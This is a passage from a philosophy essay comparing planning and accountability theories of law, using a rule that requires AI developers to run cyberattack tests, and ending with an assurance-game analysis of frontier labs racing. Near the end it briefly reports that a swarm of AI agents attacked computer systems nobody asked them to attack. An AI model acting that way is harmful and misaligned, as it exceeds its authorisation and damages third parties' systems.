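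The philosopher R. Jay Wallace raised a similar worry, which Darwall discusses in *Bipolar Obligation*. A sergeant who orders her troops to fall in gives them a reason they did not have before, but blaming someone for a moral wrong does not create the moral demand that he violated. Darwall answers that anyone can make some demands as a representative member of the moral community, and a wrongdoer is subject to such a demand whether or not anyone at the scene speaks up.

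Real communities sometimes demand terrible things and fail to demand important ones. Darwall therefore treats the moral community as an ideal rather than an actual group, as Stern (2014) notes in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*. Stern doubts that a demand an ideal community would make can bind anyone, just as people aren't bound by a contract they would have signed but didn't.

The dilemma is much less troubling for law, because a legislature that enacts the testing rule does roughly what the sergeant does. Nobody had a legal duty to run those particular tests until the legislature demanded them, and the demand then applies to each company whether or not a regulator ever writes to it.

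Stern's own main objection is that obligations may not need demands. He adds to the story a passer-by who could easily help and sees that the victim is in agony. The passer-by seems to have an obligation to step in because of the victim's pain. But pain was Darwall's example of a reason that is not second-personal, and he holds that only second-personal reasons create obligations.

Darwall could reply that someone who walked past would wrong the victim, who could justifiably resent it and so must have been entitled to demand help. Stern accepts that walking past would wrong the victim, but asks why the obligation should come from the demand rather than from the wrong itself. The passer-by might help because he sees that walking on would wrong the victim, without thinking that he is answering a demand. Stern makes a similar point about a sick dog, whose suffering seems enough to oblige its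 owner to take it to the vet. A dog cannot demand anything, so Darwall has to bring in the moral community to make the demand on its behalf.

Darwall's deepest reason for insisting on demands is that an obligation takes away a person's freedom to act otherwise, and he thinks only someone's authority can do that. Stern replies with Raz's idea that some reasons require us to disregard others. If the victim's suffering is such a reason, the passer-by must disregard his wish to get home, and being bound may mean no more than this.

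However, Darwall has a good counterexample to Raz's account of authority. He imagines an expert in Chinese cooking whose instructions would greatly improve your dinner. The expert passes Raz's test, since you would cook better by following him than by using your own judgement, but he cannot insist that you follow him, and you do not wrong him by ignoring his instructions. An independent laboratory that knows more about cyberattacks than any developer is in the same position until someone gives it authority over developers.

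Stern's objection seems strong against the claim that every obligation depends on a demand. A developer may well have had a duty not to endanger patients before anyone was in a position to demand tests. The cooking expert example shows only that good advice does not give the adviser standing to complain when people ignore it. A legislature can supply that standing, whatever other reasons developers have.

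### Law as a set of demands

In his 2007 article, Darwall proposes that the reasons law purports to give are second-personal. Lawmakers address laws to the people who must follow them and claim the authority to hold those people responsible, so laws are more than standards for assessing conduct. He writes that we respect the law differently from the way a boxer might respect an opponent's left jab.

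He explains the difference with a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The private looks likely to disobey, so she reminds him that she may put him in detention. Someone with no authority over him could threaten him with the same detention. The sergeant has to believe that her warning differs from that threat, because the private has a reason to obey her order even if he could escape the punishment. She also has to assume that he can recognise her authority, act on the order for that reason, and see for himself that he is to blame if he disobeys.

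Darwall infers that even a strict hierarchy presupposes some equality. Holding someone responsible means treating him as able to hold himself responsible, so any genuine authority must be justifiable in terms he could reasonably accept. A regulator that fined a developer for failing a secret test might scare other companies into being careful, but on this account it would not be holding the developer responsible. Darwall has individual people in mind, so to extend his argument to companies we have to assume that their officers can recognise a demand and act on it in the company's name.

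Part of the proposal is close to a tautology, as Darwall admits. Saying that a developer has a legal obligation to test already means that a legal authority demands the tests and that the developer is legally responsible for running them. Whether this gives the developer a genuine reason to comply depends on whether the authority is legitimate.

Darwall leaves that question open and takes no side between legal positivists and their critics. Both can accept that law presents itself as having authority. For a legal system to exist, some people, perhaps only officials, must treat certain institutions as having legitimate authority, but those people may be mistaken. In *Bipolar Obligation*, he adds that law as positivists understand it may not give anyone a genuine reason to obey.

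This is close to Shapiro's position that legal obligations hold from the legal point of view. But the accountability view gives a fuller description of a developer that rejects the state's authority than the planning view could, because the developer is refusing something that others claim the right to demand. They can criticise the developer for refusing, as well as predict that it will refuse.

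### Norms and conventions

A rule might give people standing to make demands and still mainly serve another purpose. Southwood and Eriksson argue from three differences between norms and conventions that norms are mainly for accountability.

Every norm involves a requirement that people accept, but a convention can exist without one, as in the earlier example of the friends who lunch at Imelda's Inn. Even the convention of driving on the left could survive if all drivers came to believe that no one was required to do anything.

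Norms can also outlast the behaviour they require, whereas a convention ends when people generally stop following it. In the swimming-pool example, the Moldovans have a norm against urinating in the pool, though most of them break it. They feel guilty when they do, and they may all wrongly believe that most people refrain. Someone might reply that their real norm is to disapprove of offenders, which they do follow. Southwood and Eriksson answer that the Moldovans object to the urinating itself. They might also disapprove of someone who refused to condemn an offender, but only because of what the offender had done.

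Taxes look like a counterexample, since many people think they must pay only if others generally do. According to the paper, this condition is part of what the norm demands, so if everybody stopped paying, the norm would still exist and nobody would be breaking it. A testing rule that bound each developer only while its rivals were also testing would work the same way.

Finally, norms, unlike conventions, do not depend on what people want. Australians accept that one must not go completely naked on the beach. Even if every one of them secretly wanted everybody to do so, they would still have the norm as long as they thought that they must keep something on and disapproved of people who did not.

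Southwood and Eriksson then consider situations where people cannot coordinate, because their interests conflict too deeply or the temptation to defect is too strong. They also consider situations where people do not need to, because they already coordinate well or have nothing to coordinate. If norms were mainly for coordination, we would expect few of them in these situations. But many important norms apply there, such as those that require large sacrifices for others or express what a group values, and they do not look like odd exceptions.

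The three differences would also make norms an odd tool for coordination, which requires people to behave as others expect but does not strictly require anyone to feel bound. These features are what one would want for accountability. For example, a parent who only ever told a child to do what the child was going to do anyway would not be holding the child to account.

These arguments work well against the idea that norms are conventions, but less well against Shapiro, who thinks planners can settle what people will do even when some would rather defect. Cases where people already coordinate are harder for him, because a plan then has less to settle but a norm still gives people something to demand.

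Southwood and Eriksson allow that accountability can help people coordinate. Once everyone drives on the left, a driver who keeps to the right breaks a more general norm against risking other people's lives. They also suggest that a wish to meet expectations others are entitled to have is steadier than self-interest, which makes people easier to rely on over time.

### From social norms to statutes

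Two years later Southwood and Eriksson joined Geoffrey Brennan and Robert Goodin in writing a book, *Explaining Norms* (2013), which brings laws into the same theory. On its definition, a principle is a norm in a group if, and only if:

1. a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, such as believing that one must comply or being disposed to resent people who do not;
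2. a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have these attitudes.

Henderson's (2014) review of the book *Explaining Norms* describes how the book separates formal norms, such as laws, from informal ones. Members of a group have to interpret informal norms and apply them to each other themselves, but they delegate the application of formal norms, including punishment, to some office or group. If AI researchers simply shunned colleagues who released untested models, they would be applying an informal norm. Under the testing rule, a regulator applies the norm and punishes violations on everyone else's behalf.

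The definition does not fit a technical statute well. Few members of the public will have any attitude towards a rule about which cyberattack tests a company must run, and fewer will know what others think about it. The theory seems to work only if the group is smaller, such as officials and developers, or if the norm is the more general one that people must obey what the legislature enacts.

The book also repeats the claim that the core function of norms is to make us accountable to one another. In another review, *Explaining Norms*, Gaus (2014) agrees that accountability is critical to many kinds of norms but cannot find what in the book's definition guarantees it. The definition includes resentment, which does seem to involve holding someone responsible. But it also includes mere beliefs about what people should do, and Gaus says he disapproves of eating sushi, though he doesn't hold anyone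 accountable for it.

Southwood and Eriksson give a possible answer in their earlier paper, where they say that to accept a principle is to accept that others have a right to expect compliance. But Darwall's man who avoids stepping on people's feet accepts a principle, and treats it as overriding, while denying that anyone has such a right. A whole society of people like him would apparently satisfy the book's definition and have a norm without accountability. The definition could exclude this society by also requiring people to accept one another's complaints as legitimate, much as Hart's account of social rules does. Accountability would then be part of the definition of a norm.

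Henderson objects that if recognised entitlements are part of what makes something a norm, then calling accountability its function is like saying that the function of automobiles is automotive transportation. He adds that coordination, like accountability, qualifies as a function on the two leading philosophical accounts of functions. According to Robert Cummins, a thing's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system it belongs to. According to Larry Wright, it is an effect that helps explain why the thing is there. Norms plausibly help groups coordinate and cooperate, which satisfies Cummins's account, and people plausibly keep some norms for that reason, which satisfies Wright's.

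Gaus has a more general doubt about the book's method. The book rejects rival theories because of cases like the Moldovans, in which English speakers would still say there is a norm. Gaus thinks a theory that ignores such unusual cases might predict actual behaviour better. He mentions Cristina Bicchieri, who explains social norms by what people expect of one another and what they prefer given those expectations. He thinks her model has generated surprising predictions that experiments support.

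Despite these objections, there is a good case that rules often create accountability and that coordination alone cannot explain them, but not that accountability is the single core function of every norm. Either way, a lawmaker would need to know more than whether the testing rule makes developers accountable, because someone has to decide who may hold them to account.

### Who may act against the wrongdoer?

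Tort law, the part of private law under which a person can sue someone for wrongs such as negligence, settles this question for a large class of injuries. Legal scholars influenced by economics have treated it mainly as a way of allocating the costs of accidents. Corrective justice theorists, including Jules Coleman and Ernest Weinrib, reply that a court in a tort case asks whether this defendant must compensate this plaintiff. They explain tort law by a duty of repair, which requires people who wrongfully injure others to compensate them fully.

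Zipursky (2003), in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, agrees with their criticism of the economists but thinks a duty of repair is the wrong replacement. He gives three reasons:

1. Courts award a variety of remedies, many of which have nothing to do with making the victim whole.
2. In a wide range of cases, defendants have wrongfully and foreseeably injured someone by tort law's own standards, but the law does not hold them liable.
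3. The law does not place wrongdoers under an unconditional duty to pay those they injure. A judgment makes a defendant liable, and courts give judgment only when a plaintiff sues.

Civil recourse theory, which Zipursky has developed with John Goldberg, starts from the plaintiff's decision to sue. The state gives people who have been wronged the power to act against the wrongdoer through the courts, and it imposes liability only if they choose to use that power. Goldberg and Zipursky justify this as part of a social contract, in which citizens give up the liberty to retaliate and the state provides a civil alternative.

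In *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability* (2011), Stephen Darwall and Julian Darwall connect this theory with the example of the trodden foot. They distinguish two kinds of authority. Victims have individual authority over those who wrong them, so they alone may decide whether to complain, seek an apology or compensation, forgive, or do nothing. Everyone also has representative authority, as a member of the community, to hold people responsible for doing wrong. Darwall and Darwall see tort law as the legal expression of individual authority and criminal law as the legal expression of representative authority, which is why public officials can prosecute an offender whom the victim would rather leave alone.

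If criminals used an untested model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could accept the developer's apology and decline to sue. That would settle the matter between the hospital and the developer, but it would not prevent a state attorney general from bringing a case on behalf of the public.

The Darwalls disagree with Goldberg and Zipursky about revenge. Zipursky had suggested that punitive damages allow plaintiffs to be vindictive, and Goldberg had described the ideas behind civil recourse theory as partly "retaliatory". The Darwalls think this belongs to a culture of honour, where a person who is insulted can recover his status only by returning the insult. By contrast, someone who holds another person accountable both demands respect and shows it. The plaintiff has to rely on standards that apply to her as much as to the defendant, and the defendant gets a chance to answer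 in open court. The Darwalls think defenders of civil recourse theory could easily drop the talk of revenge.

The Darwalls also consider Arthur Ripstein's version of corrective justice, which draws on Immanuel Kant. On this theory, people have a right to their own bodies and property, and a lawsuit recovers what was theirs all along. This explains why only the victim can sue, since only she may decide what happens to her own things. But Kant understood a right as an authorisation to use coercion. The Darwalls object that such a right would only stop the wrongdoer from complaining when the victim uses force, through a court or otherwise, to get her property back. It would not make him answerable to her for having taken it, and Kelsen's theory had a similar gap.

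Civil recourse theory makes a persuasive case that at least one large body of law is built around the standing of particular people. It fits the testing rule less well. As *Civil Recourse as Accountability* stresses, the theory concerns wrongs that injure someone, and a violation without a victim cannot give rise to a civil action. A developer that skips its tests and gets lucky has broken the rule without injuring anyone. For anyone to be able to demand an explanation at that stage, the legislature has to grant standing that does not depend on an injury.

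## Which view has the better arguments, and can one rule serve both functions?

The planning view and the accountability view conflict directly in one exchange. It began when Shapiro, who had not yet worked out the planning theory, was arguing about whether moral standards can be part of the law. Hart had held that officials identify the law by a "rule of recognition", their shared practice of treating certain things, such as acts of Parliament, as sources of law. He also thought this rule could mention morality. Officials might, for example, accept that no unjust punishment is lawful. Philosophers who agree with Hart on this are called inclusive legal positivists. Shapiro, an exclusive positivist, thinks they are wrong.

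### Does a legal rule have to change what people do?

Shapiro (2000), in *Law, morality, and the guidance of conduct*, argued that Hart could not consistently hold this position, because Hart was also committed to the claim that law must be able to make a practical difference. Shapiro proposed a test for whether a rule can do so:

1. Take someone who conforms to the rule as a result of appealing to it in her practical reasoning.
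2. Imagine that she had not appealed to it.
3. If she might then not have conformed, the rule makes a practical difference for her. If she would have conformed anyway, it does not.
4. If the rule cannot make a difference for anyone, it is not capable of making a practical difference at all.

He then refined the test, because people can appeal to the same rule under different descriptions. Someone might keep a promise because morality requires it, even though the law requires it too. To tell whether the rule makes a difference as law, we have to ask what that person would have done without appealing to it as a legal rule.

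The test is broad in two respects. Judges count as conforming to a rule when they evaluate other people's conduct in line with it. People who obey only because they fear the penalty also count, provided that knowing the law led them to conform. The testing rule passes easily, since a developer about to release a model might look up the rule and wait.

In *How an Understanding of the Second Personal Standpoint Can Change Our Understanding*, a 2005 article that draws on Darwall, Robin Kar works through Shapiro's argument using an invented rule of recognition for contracts. Under this rule, if someone makes a promise and gets something in return (consideration, in legal terms), the promise is legally binding if and only if morality requires the person to keep it. Suppose morality does require this in a particular case, and a judge holds the promise binding.

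The rule of recognition made a practical difference here, because the judge would have decided the other way if it had made promises legally unenforceable. But Shapiro thinks the moral rule about keeping promises made no difference. If the judge had not appealed to that rule as law, and had relied on some other authority to tell her what the rule of recognition required, she would still have had to decide as morality requires. Shapiro assumes that moral rules do not begin or cease to exist, so her decision would have been the same. He concludes that a moral standard cannot guide anyone as law if it counts as law only because of its moral content. A statute can guide people as law because the legislature might have passed a different one.

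Kar accepts the test for the sake of argument and points to a possibility that Shapiro left out, in which a judge applies the same moral rule without treating it as law. Kar imagines a single judge with different attitudes, but the point is easier to see with two judges. Both use the rule of recognition to work out what the law requires. Both think that breaking the promise was wrong and that the person who received it (the promisee) may justifiably be indignant. One accepts the law's authority, so she also thinks that the promisee may bring a legal claim and obtain the usual remedies. The other has always distrusted the legal system and became a judge to subvert it. She can report correctly that the law requires people to keep such promises, but she does not believe that this gives the promisee standing to make a legal claim.

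Shapiro could answer that the judges differ over the law as a whole. The subversive judge denies legal standing to everyone under every rule, so her disagreement with her colleague does not seem to come from this moral rule. Kar's reply also depends on a judge who accepts the rule of recognition as a way of identifying the law but rejects the authority of the law it identifies. Kar admits that the two attitudes usually go together and claims only that they can logically be separated.

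Another of Kar's examples avoids this difficulty. A mother learns that her child is struggling to choose between suitors, partly because of a sense of duty to the family. She says, "Do what you ultimately think is best." This gives the child almost no guidance, because the child was presumably trying to do that already. But the mother has given up any right to complain about the choice, and she may have gained a right to complain if the child does not make it freely.

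A legislature could do something similar by ordering developers to take whatever precautions against cyberattacks they morally ought to take. A conscientious developer would learn nothing from this order about which precautions to take, but a state attorney general could then ask the company what precautions it took and why it thought they were enough. Shapiro might say that such a statute directs judges to a standard outside the law. Whether he is right matters little to someone deciding whether to enact it.

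### Is the wider test arbitrary?

Kar's reply depends on a wider idea of practical difference, in which a rule can matter by changing what people may demand of one another, even if it changes nobody's conclusion about what to do. Shapiro had already complained that critics cannot choose a conception of guidance simply to suit their argument. Kar agrees and offers ten reasons for the wider idea. Many of them concern what Hart believed, so they help to show that he was consistent but would not persuade someone who thinks he was mistaken.

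Some of the arguments apply more generally. Kar notes that Hart's argument against equating obligation with likely punishment relied partly on how officials treat rules. Kar adds that officials dealing with a breach usually care less about how they themselves should act than about what others may now demand of the person who committed it. The wider version also helps to distinguish legal duties from moral ones. The two can look the same to someone deciding what to do, since both are supposed to override many of her other reasons. It is easier to tell them apart by what other people may do about a breach. Late in his career, Hart wrote that when judges speak of someone's legal duty, they may mean what "may legally be demanded or exacted from him".

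Kar also thinks the narrower version is arbitrary in its own way, since theorists adopted it partly because nobody had clearly described an alternative. This seems fair. Shapiro himself counts a judge's evaluations as a way of conforming to a rule, and a judge who allows a claim to proceed acts differently from one who dismisses it. Differences in standing will therefore often lead officials to act differently.

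Still, Kar shows only that standing is one of the differences law can make. Kar even credits Shapiro's position with treating law as something that helps people coordinate on what they owe one another. Shapiro's later argument for exclusive positivism, which starts from the claim that laws are plans, does not rely on this test.

### Four test cases

The planning view seems to fit the rule about which side of the road to drive on well. It explains why drivers need a rule and why either side would have worked. It has more trouble explaining drivers' complaints about those who break traffic rules. In *Homo Ludicus*, Sardo and Esposito consider what one driver might say to another who has run a red light. They suggest that on Shapiro's theory, the complaint would be that the other driver is not following the plan the two share. Sardo and Esposito would rather drop shared plans and treat laws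 as focal points, which are solutions that stand out enough that everybody expects everybody else to choose them. The complaint would then be that the other driver did not play the game as people expected.

But "expect" has two senses. If I only predicted that you would stop, I would be surprised when you didn't, and perhaps trust my predictions less. To have grounds for complaint, I must have been entitled to expect it *of* you, and the accountability view is a theory of that entitlement. *What are social norms?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2026) describes how a useful pattern can come with such entitlements. On London Underground escalators, people stand on the right and walk on the left, an arrangement the planning view explains. Anyone who blocks the left side will hear tutting and an irritable "excuse me!", which the accountability view explains. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that these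 public reactions create or maintain the norm.

Suppose the law requires landlords to replace lead water pipes at their own expense, and most of them don't. The planning view can explain why this is still the law, since the legislature adopted it and officials treat it as valid. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a related point about promises, which exist because somebody made them, whatever the parties' attitudes are now. But a plan that most people ignore doesn't settle what will happen, and a new tenant would be foolish to rely on it for safe water. Shapiro could recommend inspections and fines, which might repair the plan. The accountability view explains what the rule does in the meantime. It lets a tenant complain of the breach, and the landlord cannot truthfully reply that the pipes are none of the tenant's business.

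This has a limit. If the authorities ignore nearly every landlord and then single one out, that landlord can reasonably ask "Why me?", and once people stop taking any of the complaints seriously, accountability has failed along with coordination. Theorists of social norms disagree about how much conformity a norm needs. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that Hart's theory requires most members of the group to follow a rule as well as accept it, while the theory in *Explaining Norms* requires no conformity at all. Of these theories, only the kind that separates acceptance from conformity can account for the tenant's complaint.

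A rule that fishing boats must throw back undersized cod is harder for the accountability view to explain, because a breach has no particular victim. One skipper's small fish make no noticeable difference to anybody, so no one is in a position to forgive him or sue for compensation. Planning theorists don't need a victim. They can explain the rule as setting a size limit that lets the stock recover and gives crews and inspectors a common standard. Accountability theorists can answer that the skipper is responsible to the whole community, which is how Darwall and Darwall understand criminal law. Other crews, who threw back their own small fish, will probably feel this strongly. But this answer leaves open who should check the nets, so it is less informative than the theory's account of the broken promise, which identifies the promisee as the person with the claim.

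Which view better explains a rule that nobody can enforce depends on why nobody can enforce it. Suppose no court has the power to apply a treaty between two countries. If one government breaks it openly, the other can protest, and the offender may well offer an excuse, which would be odd if it did not accept that the other could demand compliance. The planning view explains why governments that want the treaty to succeed will follow it, but the accountability view also explains the protest and the excuse. The planning view explains more when nobody can find out who broke the rule. For example, students who have taken an exam may be forbidden to discuss it with friends who will take it tomorrow. If no one can find out who talked, no one can direct a complaint at the right person, but honest students can still use the rule to decide what to say, much as Shapiro's islanders follow their plans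 without any punishment.

### Coordinating the punishment

Private people may be able to enforce a rule together even where no official can. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modeled a legal order with no police and no court able to force anyone to do anything. They have in mind places such as medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the towns where European merchant guilds traded.

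In the model, two buyers, A and B, each deal separately with the same seller in every period, without end. A buyer pays a price P in advance for goods that are worth V to her, and it costs the seller c to deliver them as promised. In any period there is a probability θ that the seller can save c by cutting a corner in a way that a given buyer would judge wrongful, leaving her with goods worth nothing. Hadfield and Weingast also assume that:

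- each buyer judges the seller by private standards that nobody else can discover at reasonable cost;
- neither buyer cares what happens to the other;
- buying is worthwhile even if the seller cheats at every opportunity, so (1 − θ)V is greater than P;
- the only available punishment is to stop buying, and the seller will be deterred if both buyers do so for one period.

A seller who cheats saves c now. If both buyers then boycott him, he loses 2(P − c) in the next period, which he discounts by a factor δ. The threat deters him if c is less than 2δ(P − c).

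But such a threat is hard for the buyers to make. Neither B nor the seller knows what A regards as cheating, and once the seller has cheated A, a boycott costs both buyers money and cannot undo the loss.

Hadfield and Weingast solve the first difficulty by adding an institution that supplies a "common logic", a public way of classifying deliveries as wrongful or not, so that everybody gets the same answer. Their examples include village elders, the English common law and the Law Merchant. The institution in the model has no power to punish. If a buyer complains, it announces whether the delivery was wrongful, and if it was, both buyers boycott the seller for one period.

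The second difficulty is explaining why B would give up a period's profit because the seller cheated A. If B keeps buying, A and the seller will infer that the common classification no longer suits her. They will expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller will go back to cheating both buyers whenever he can. B joins the boycott so that they will continue to expect her to join the next one.

Whether this is worth it depends on how often the institution agrees with her. Let r be the share of deliveries B would consider wrongful that the institution would also classify as wrongful. If she is sure that A will keep taking part, B should boycott when

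δθrV / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − θ)V − P.

The left side is the present value of the losses that deterrence will save her, and the right side is the profit she gives up now. In an invented example, the goods are worth 100 to her and cost her 60, the seller can save 30 by cheating, θ is 0.1 and δ is 0.8. A boycott by one buyer would cost the seller only 24 in present value, but a joint boycott would cost him 48, which is enough to deter him. B would give up 30 by boycotting, and the future benefit is worth 40r, so she will take part if r is at least 0.75. If she thinks A might drop out, the institution has to agree with her more often than that.

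Hadfield and Weingast prove that when these conditions hold for both buyers, there is an equilibrium in which the seller avoids everything the institution would classify as wrongful, and both buyers would boycott him if he did not. They do not model how a society would reach this equilibrium, but they argue that the institution will need many of the features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. For example, its classifications must be public, general and stable for buyers to predict how well it would protect them.

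This differs from ordinary theories of law as coordination. Drivers who know which side of the road others will use have enough reason to use it too. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need a further reason to act on what they know, because they lose something by punishing. The people who have to coordinate are also the enforcers. This is the most precise reconciliation of the two views so far: people can hold a wrongdoer to account effectively only if they agree on what counts as a wrong, and a public rule can create that agreement.

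Still, Darwall would not count all of it as accountability. B joins the boycott to protect her own future profits and owes A nothing. The seller loses money but does not have to accept that anyone had the authority to demand better. He is in much the same position as Darwall's private would be if a stranger threatened him with detention.

The protection may also be narrow. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if A and B belong to an elite and their boycott is enough to deter the seller, the common logic can ignore wrongs against a third buyer, C, who is a peasant. On Darwall's view, C would be as entitled to complain as anyone. The model explains why the powerful would maintain a system of complaints among themselves, but giving C standing requires a moral argument or a way to make C's cooperation necessary.

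Real people may be less calculating than these buyers. In experiments that Hadfield and Weingast describe, students and people from societies on several continents paid to punish those who broke norms, even though the punishers gained nothing material by it. Some economists attribute this to anger. If they are right, a common classification may be useful partly because it directs people's anger at the same offenders.

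### When is it fair to blame someone?

Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that blame is fitting only where there is a shared rule. Building on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and similar "reactive attitudes", he argues that it is fitting to resent someone only if we can reasonably expect that person and ourselves to recognise the same justified demand. Thoughtful people reach different conclusions about morality, so we cannot usually expect strangers to recognise a demand that is supposed to hold independently of any social practice. A social norm can make the demand known to everyone. Van Schoelandt concludes that a significant part of a society's social norms are also moral norms, though many theorists sharply separate the two.

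One objection is that we would resent a murderer who did not know that murder was wrong. Van Schoelandt replies that when we feel this resentment, we assume the murderer knew or should have known. If someone could not have known, the likely explanation is something like severe mental illness or intense indoctrination, which does make resentment less fitting.

This reply relies heavily on the phrase "should have known". If people should know that murder is wrong whatever the norms around them, then they can recognise some demands without a social norm. Van Schoelandt's argument is more convincing for demands that nobody could work out from conscience alone. Most regulation is like this, including any rule about which cyberattack tests to run and when.

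Van Schoelandt also discusses periods when norms are changing. In 2017 the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel published an article that mentioned a trans woman's former name in parentheses, and partly for that reason, critics called for the journal to retract it. He thinks it very plausible that Tuvel, whose work supported transgender people, did not realise what a very new norm required. In the first months of the testing rule, a developer that misread it in good faith might likewise owe the regulator an explanation without deserving much resentment.

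Van Schoelandt's argument requires that people recognise the demand, but not that they all obey it. Everyone in the earlier example could know that landlords must replace lead pipes, even if few landlords do. His argument therefore gives accountability theorists a reason to want public rules, which planners also want, but it does not make successful coordination a condition of fair blame.

### Which function gives way?

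A rule that is excellent for planning can still be a poor basis for complaints. If the testing rule lists twelve tests, developers will know exactly what to do, and hospitals will be able to compare the results. But if a developer passes all twelve while its engineers know of a danger that none of the tests covers, the company has a complete answer to anyone who complains under the rule. The legislature could replace the list with a duty to take reasonable precautions, which would let people complain about the hidden danger, but developers would then have to guess what a court will consider reasonable, and they might guess differently.

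If the legislature chose the list out of distrust, Shapiro would have a judge keep to it even when someone has a good complaint that it doesn't cover. Accountability theorists can reply that people wanted the rule largely so they could object to dangerous releases, and this release was dangerous. They could still accept the list, as long as the injured hospital can sue under another law.

Forgiveness creates a less obvious conflict. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a cheated buyer could keep quiet, but once the institution has declared the delivery wrongful, she has to join the boycott. If she accepts an apology and goes on buying, the others will conclude that joint boycotts are over. Darwall and Darwall, by contrast, leave forgiveness to the victim. If punishment depends on the victim taking part, it cannot be reliable while she is free to waive it. Public prosecution separates punishment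 from the victim's decision, but then her forgiveness no longer ends the matter.

Another conflict concerns who interprets the rule. Hadfield and Weingast think a common classification needs a single final authority to resolve gaps and ambiguities, because if buyers interpret it differently, nobody can tell whether a buyer who didn't join a boycott made an honest mistake or stopped cooperating. They suspect the system could survive some ambiguity but have not proved it. Giving more people standing to complain introduces more interpretations of the rule, at least until the final authority has ruled on them. Restricting standing to one regulator keeps the interpretation consistent, but then everyone else depends on that regulator's willingness to act.

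None of these writers offers a general ranking of the two functions. Van Schoelandt, like Hadfield and Weingast, gives good reasons to think that accountability usually requires some prior agreement about what the rules are. It does not follow that lawmakers should protect that agreement first, because people may want it mainly as a means of holding others accountable.

When everyone wants to coordinate, it seems right to put predictability ahead of the ability to complain, since few people will have reason to complain. When some parties gain by breaking a rule, even a perfectly clear rule does little for the people they harm if no one can invoke it, so it may be worth giving up some predictability to let those people object. The hard cases are rules that involve both situations. For example, developers may be glad to agree on a common set of tests but still be tempted to skip them, and the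 planning view and the accountability view differ on whether outsiders should be able to challenge the agreed set.

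## Do AI developers need a plan to follow or someone to answer to?

Whether a shared plan is enough depends largely on what each developer would do if it were sure its rivals were being careful. Suppose two developers are each about to finish a model. Each has to choose between care (running the cyberattack tests and waiting for the safeguards) and speed (releasing the model at once). Neither knows what the other will choose.

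### A game with two developers

Each developer's payoff below counts profit, reputation and any concern it has for safety. If both developers are careful, each gets 4. If both are fast, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and the risk of disaster is greater. A careful developer with a fast rival gets 0, because it loses customers without removing the danger. The payoff for being fast against a careful rival depends on how much a lead is worth.

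| The developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4 | 0 |
| Speed, if a lead is worth little | 3 | 2 |
| Speed, if a lead is worth a lot | 5 | 2 |
| Speed, if a lead is worth a lot and the expected penalty is 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

If racing against a careful rival is worth 3, this is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it is confident enough that the other will. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Care is then worth 4p on average, and speed is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is the better choice when p is more than two-thirds. Two developers who would both like to be careful can therefore end up racing if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will race. A credible shared plan can solve this. Once both developers expect each other to follow the testing rule, neither has a reason to break it,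 even if nobody checks.

If racing against a careful rival yields 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now has an expected payoff of 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from being careful, however confident the developer is that its rival will be careful. Both developers therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were careful. Announcing a plan doesn't help, because a developer would gain by breaking the plan even if it were sure that its rival would follow it.

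The effect of a penalty for speed depends on the expected penalty, f, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. A fine that costs the developer 6 and has a one-in-four chance of being imposed gives an f of 1.5. A developer does better by being careful when p, the chance that its rival will be careful, is more than 2 − f. If f is below 1, the penalty doesn't change the developer's best choice. If f is between 1 and 2, the penalty restores the assurance game. At 1.5, for example, a developer needs only a better than even chance that its rival will be careful. If f is above 2, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

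When the penalty is in the middle range, developers need both the penalty and a plan. Two companies that expect each other to race will still race, because racing with the penalty gives each 0.5 and being careful gives 0. But if a public rule leads each to expect the other to be careful, the penalty makes it safe to be careful too, and neither company is penalized. Accountability can thus create the conditions for coordination. A penalty above 2 is enough to make developers careful without a plan, though they may still need one to know which tests to run.

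Losing customers or staff would deter a developer just as a fine would, although deterrence alone is not accountability in Darwall's sense. If inspectors can see whether a developer ran its tests, a penalty for skipping them becomes more likely. Publishing the inspectors' findings also gives rivals better grounds for confidence that the developer ran them.

### Which game are frontier developers playing?

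Much of the public evidence fits both games. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This suggests that a careful developer with fast rivals does badly, which is true in both games.

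The same goes for the failure of an earlier appeal. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow. That lack of confidence would explain the failure in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would have carried on even if they had been confident.

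Better evidence would show what a developer does when it believes its rivals are holding back. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. But a company that hoped to race while its rivals waited would have reason to say the same, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements.

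Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that:

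1. each frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, while the other two proposals depend on other companies or governments. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and developers in an assurance game would need that verification.

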